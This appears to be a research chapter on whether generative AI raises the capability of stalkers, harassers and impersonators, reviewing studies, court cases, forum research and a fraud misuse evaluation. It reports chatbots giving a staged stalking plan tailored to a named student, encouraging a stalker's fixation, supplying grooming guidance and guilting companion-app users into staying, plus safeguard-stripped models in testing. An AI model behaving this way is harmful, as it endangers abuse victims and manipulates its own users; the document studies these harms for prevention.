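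Kelley and colleagues held six-hour workshops with 43 people who work on online safety, including a group concerned with hate and harassment. Participants thought that generative AI greatly increases the scale and speed of attacks and makes harmful content easier to create. They know the field well, but these are their opinions, and nobody in the workshops had measured the trend.

### Steps that took skill and steps that took nerve

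For each of four kinds of abuse, the table separates the steps that took skill before AI from those that took only time or nerve. The last column lists possibilities rather than findings.

| Abuse | Steps that took skill | Steps that took time or nerve | What AI may add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalking | Tracing someone who has moved away; entering an account without the password | Reading posts, watching, following, turning up | Faster searches, planning, encouragement |
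| Harassment | Sending messages automatically from many accounts | Writing and sending abuse | More messages, in more varied wording |
| Impersonation | Imitating a voice | Opening a false profile, talking to strangers in the victim's name | A convincing voice, conversation at any hour |
| Coercive control | Very few | Checking a partner's phone, isolating and threatening them | More fluent messages, advice, encouragement |

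Gathering information is probably the part of stalking that AI changes most. A former partner usually knows where the victim lives, works and spends her evenings, but someone fixated on a near-stranger has to piece this together from posts, timetables and public records. That takes patience more than expertise, and a chatbot that can search the web might reduce a week of it to minutes. Following the victim home still takes nerve, which a chatbot can affect only by encouraging the stalker.

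Harassing someone from hundreds of accounts takes skill that harassing them from one does not. Platforms often catch mass messages by looking for repeated patterns. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) point out in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* that AI-generated text varies more, which makes these checks less effective.

Before generative AI, an impersonator could already open a false profile with copied photographs, but keeping up conversations with dozens of strangers took hours, and imitating the victim's voice took a talent few people have. Voice cloning is the closest parallel to image tools because it removes the need for that talent.

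Coercive control is a lasting pattern of monitoring, isolation and threats that one person uses to dominate a partner or relative. It depends on shared accounts, shared money and knowledge of what the victim fears. Many of the abusers that Freed and colleagues described picked up the victim's phone and used its ordinary menus, which required little skill that AI could replace.

### The Swansea University report on chatbots

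*Invisible No More* (McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues, 2026), from Swansea University, is the broadest study of chatbots in this kind of abuse. It sorts violence against women and girls that involves chatbots into four categories. In *chatbot-driven* abuse, the chatbot starts the abuse, for example by sending the user unwanted sexual messages. In *chatbot-enabled* abuse, the chatbot gives a person advice, material or encouragement for abusing someone else. *Chatbot-simulated* abuse is role play of rape, incest or child sexual abuse, and *chatbot-normalising* abuse consists of replies that excuse or trivialise violence.

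Only chatbot-enabled abuse closely matches interpersonal abuse, in which a person chooses a victim. In the chatbot-driven category, the victim is often the user. McGlynn and colleagues discuss coercive control mainly in this category, and their examples are companion apps that make users feel guilty for leaving, not people who use a chatbot to control a partner. Role play and approving replies from a chatbot may weaken someone's conscience, but that is a different effect from lowering the skill barrier.

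The evidence is thin, as McGlynn and colleagues stress. Their search returned 2,345 studies, of which 16 were relevant, comprising 12 academic studies and four reports by organisations such as UNESCO. Only five of the 12 academic studies had passed peer review, six concerned a single companion app, and nine relied on data from 2023 or earlier. The team also interviewed 15 experts from support services, the technology sector and the law, but no victims, because the five-month project left too little time to interview them safely.

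McGlynn and colleagues attribute the shortage of studies to "epistemic invisibility", meaning that researchers fail to recognise these harms as violence against women. Half of the 12 academic studies described relevant conduct, such as online harassment of particular people, without identifying it as violence against women. This is a good reason not to treat the shortage as evidence that the abuse is rare, but it doesn't show that the abuse is common.

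The most direct evidence on stalking comes from tests of chatbots. McGlynn and colleagues describe investigators who asked Grok how to stalk a former partner. Grok gave them a plan divided into stages, from the days after the break-up to physical violence. When the investigators asked about a classmate, named a university and said the classmate was a student athlete, Grok used game schedules and social media profiles to make its plan more specific. The domestic abuse charity Refuge also obtained harmful advice when it tested chatbots.

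These tests show that help was available, but they don't measure how much it would improve a stalker's abilities. McGlynn and colleagues call chatbot-enabled abuse "markedly more dangerous" than earlier abuse through technology. One of them obtained a short guide to grooming techniques from ChatGPT, though they acknowledged that ordinary search engines offer similar information. In their view, the chatbot provided the information faster and tailored it to the user. That is plausible, and researchers could test it by giving a control group web search, as the biology trials did.

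Chatbots may contribute to stalking and harassment more by encouraging users than by giving them information. McGlynn and colleagues cite the news site Futurism, which identified at least ten cases in which chatbots, mainly ChatGPT, reinforced a user's fixation on a real person. Some of these users went on to harass or stalk that person. A chatbot that tells a man he shares a special bond with a woman doesn't teach him how to stalk her, but it may encourage him to keep pursuing her when friends would have told him to stop.

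The number of contacts with a helpline can rise without any increase in abuse. Emma Pickering of Refuge told the report's team that chatbots increasingly refer people to the charity, which has considerably increased contacts with its helpline, many of them from people who need a different service.

### What court cases prove

A court case can prove that someone used AI at a particular step of a crime, but rarely that the step would have failed without it. A collection of cases can't supply a rate either, because prosecutors see a small and unusually severe selection of offenders. The most useful part of a case is often the record of what the offender did before having access to AI.

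James Florence Jr. is a good example because he began stalking women before generative chatbots were widely available. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Serial Cyberstalker Who Terrorized Women for 16 Years Sentenced to Nine Years* (2025), he targeted more than a dozen women, most of whom he knew well, between 2008 and 2024. He programmed at least three chatbots with one victim's name, image and personal details. The chatbots held sexual conversations with strangers and told them how to contact or find her. For another victim, he invented an online persona and posted her home address with an invitation to strangers, apparently without using a chatbot.

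The chatbots probably made the impersonation more persistent and convincing, since they could answer strangers while Florence slept. But Florence was an IT professional who also broke into accounts and ran more than 60 fake ones, so his case is weak evidence about unskilled offenders. Most of his 16-year campaign also came before such chatbots were widely available, so AI cannot explain why it began.

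A case from Maryland is better evidence of a new ability. In January 2024, a recording spread online in which a high school principal seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Newsday reports that, according to police and prosecutors, the school's former athletics director, Dazhon Darien, had generated the voice with AI. In April 2025, he accepted four months in jail for disrupting school operations under an Alford plea, acknowledging the evidence without admitting guilt.

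Very few people could have imitated the principal's voice convincingly without software. Someone with the same grievance could have invented a quotation or forged an email, but listeners tend to trust a familiar voice. The Banner reported that one Instagram account that carried the clip had more than 340,000 followers. GZERO Media's *Alleged AI crime rocks Maryland high school* reports that the principal had to leave the school temporarily. The case suggests that voice cloning makes a fabrication more plausible, and that a single recording can do great damage.

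A chatbot allegedly encouraged Brett Dadig, who pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 11 counts of cyberstalking, interstate stalking and interstate threats, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026). He had harassed 11 women from five states in person, on social media and through his podcast. Court Watch's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the Haters, Indictment Says* reports prosecutors' allegations that he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", and that it encouraged him to continue the podcast and visit more gyms to meet women.

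None of this required a skill that Dadig lacked. ChatGPT may have prolonged his campaign or led him to approach more women, but he also had other reasons to continue. TribLive reports that his lawyer told the court he had been severely mentally ill at the time. Without a record of how he behaved before he began confiding in ChatGPT, nobody can say how much of the stalking it caused.

James Strahler II, of Ohio, was the first person in the US convicted under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, he had installed more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 AI models on his phone. He used AI to make sexual images, but his campaign also relied on calls, voicemails and text messages. The case fits the idea that AI helps abusers more when the abuse requires images than when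 it requires only words.

### Fraud tests that found little help

Researchers who have studied AI in fraud and hacking are more sceptical about uplift. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models for the UK AI Security Institute on scenarios involving romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft. Each conversation had 12 fixed prompts, two for each stage of the crime, from planning to reaching more victims. Another language model graded the responses on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 6.

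On actionability, meaning how ready the material was to use, 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2, where 2 means generic information. Another 5.6% scored 4 or higher, the level of ready-to-use material. Among responses from two models altered to remove their safeguards, 22.5% reached that level. But those two models supplied about 6% of all responses, so roughly three-quarters of the ready-to-use material must have come from the other 12.

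The percentages are per response, but an offender may need only one good response in a conversation. If high scores were spread randomly across responses, about half of all 12-prompt conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.944¹² ≈ 0.50). High scores cluster in certain models, so the true share is probably lower, but the risk per conversation could still be several times the risk per response.

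Mai and colleagues measured what models produced, not capability uplift. Nobody attempted a fraud with or without AI, and experts estimated what an ordinary web search would have found. Scores differed little between prompts representing amateurs, technically skilled individuals and organised groups, which means that the models gave each kind of offender similar help. The scores don't show how much an amateur would gain from that help, because no amateurs took part.

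The test covers only a small part of interpersonal abuse. A fraudster has to win a stranger's trust to get money, whereas a former partner already knows the victim and may want only to frighten her. He can write a threat himself, so a model's refusal to write one makes little difference. Only one of the 14 models could search the web, which is what made Grok's advice about the classmate so specific. The AI Security Institute's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* reports that the test did not include images, audio or video, so its results don't cover voice cloning.

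### Ready-made scripts on underground forums

Hughes and colleagues looked at what offenders said they did. They searched a large archive of cybercrime forums for AI-related words and found 97,895 threads started between November 2022 and 10 December 2025. Many of these mentioned AI only in passing. The team analysed a sample of 3,203 threads closely, and one researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

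Beginners found AI coding tools of little use and preferred scripts that others had already written and tested. People who could already program saved some time. AI was more useful in simple schemes that make a little money from each of many attempts, such as spam websites, mass-produced e-books, social media bots and some romance scams. In early 2025, one seller of sexual content claimed to use real-time voice cloning to win customers' trust.

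The preference for ready-made scripts probably has a parallel in stalking, since someone who can install a finished spying app has no reason to ask a chatbot to write one. Even a very capable AI adds little to a task that a simple tool already does.

In other respects, the forums are a poor guide to personally motivated offenders. Hughes and colleagues argue that if AI had greatly helped cybercriminals, sellers would have begun to offer new tools and guides. That is reasonable for people who make money from their methods or want other hackers' respect, but a man who harasses his former partner has no reason to advertise how he does it and may never visit such a forum. Hughes and colleagues consider AI-assisted harassment a more urgent concern than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime, and say that mainstream tools and social media platforms enable most of this harassment.

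### Whether newer evidence changes these findings

Both studies describe the technology of 2025. More capable models may not have changed the fraud result, because safeguards mattered more than capability. Mai and colleagues found no sign that newer models gave more help, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the newest they tested, gave the least actionable help when the prompts hid their criminal purpose. However, scores of 5 and 6 required a tool that could carry out tasks by itself, which Mai and colleagues thought was beyond the models of the time. AI agents have since removed much of that limit, as RAND's second cyber study showed, so a repeat of the test could produce more high scores wherever safeguards fail.

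The forum study is more out of date. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, describes a small group of relatively unskilled hackers who used Claude and ChatGPT to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government records, a theft that became public in February 2026. Neves also cites the security company CrowdStrike, which counted 89% more attacks by AI-enabled adversaries in 2025 than in 2024. Those attacks might have happened without AI, but the Mexican case is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI hardly helps people with little skill.

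Even a steep rise in AI-assisted attacks on companies and governments is weak evidence about stalking. The most likely connection is that a stalker without the victim's password might direct an AI agent to break into her accounts. Offenders who live with the victim, or once did, often have an easier way in. Acquaintances and strangers are the most likely to benefit, because they have neither her phone nor the answers to her security questions.

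Neves also found AI tools for doxxing (publishing someone's private details) on sale in the channels of violent extremist groups. One was advertised as producing results in seconds. Some members of these groups pursue particular people, so the tools are relevant to interpersonal abuse. The advertisements show that sellers expect customers, but not how well the tools work or how many people use them.

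### Measuring volume, persistence and plausibility

A test of whether someone can complete a task would miss most of what AI may add here, because nearly everyone can already send a threat. Four other measures would capture more of it: messages per day, victims per offender, duration, and how credible the victim found the abuse. The first three combine into a simple total for each offender:

M = v × d × m

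Here v is the number of victims, d is the average length of each victim's abuse in days, and m is the average number of messages each victim receives per day. Suppose that without AI a man sends one woman 10 messages a day for 30 days, a total of 300. With AI but no new skill, he targets two women for 60 days each and sends each of them 25 messages a day, a total of 3,000, or ten times the volume.

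The count of messages per day should include calls, messages from every account the offender uses, and messages that a filter blocks. If researchers left out blocked messages, a better filter would make it seem that the offender had sent fewer. Researchers should separately count messages from strangers whom the offender has sent to the victim, as Florence did. Victims rarely know whom else an offender has targeted, so the number of victims per offender has to come from police files or from platforms that can link several accounts to one person.

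A campaign's duration runs from the first unwanted contact to the last. Researchers should count a campaign that is still going when a study ends as unfinished, because treating it as complete would understate how long the most persistent offenders continue. They should also record why each campaign stopped, because an arrest cuts a campaign short.

Researchers should measure credibility separately, because one fake recording that an employer believes may do more harm than a thousand crude insults. Victims could rate from 0 to 10 how much they believed a message, or how much people they know believed one that impersonated them. Where possible, researchers should also ask the recipients of impersonating messages, since a victim may not learn who was deceived. Researchers could test voice cloning harmlessly, with the speaker's consent, by playing her acquaintances a neutral sentence in her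 real voice, in a cloned version and from an untrained mimic. The acquaintances would then say which recordings they thought were genuine.

Attributing any change to AI is harder, because a victim usually can't tell whether software wrote a message. Chat records on a seized phone can show when the offender began using AI for the abuse. Some stalkers escalate without AI, so researchers could compare the change in the offender's behaviour after that date with the change among offenders who never used AI, at the same stage of their campaigns. If AI users went from 10 to 25 messages a day while the others went from 10 to 15, the estimated effect would be 10 messages a day. Even that could be too high, since offenders who are about to escalate may be more likely to start using a chatbot.
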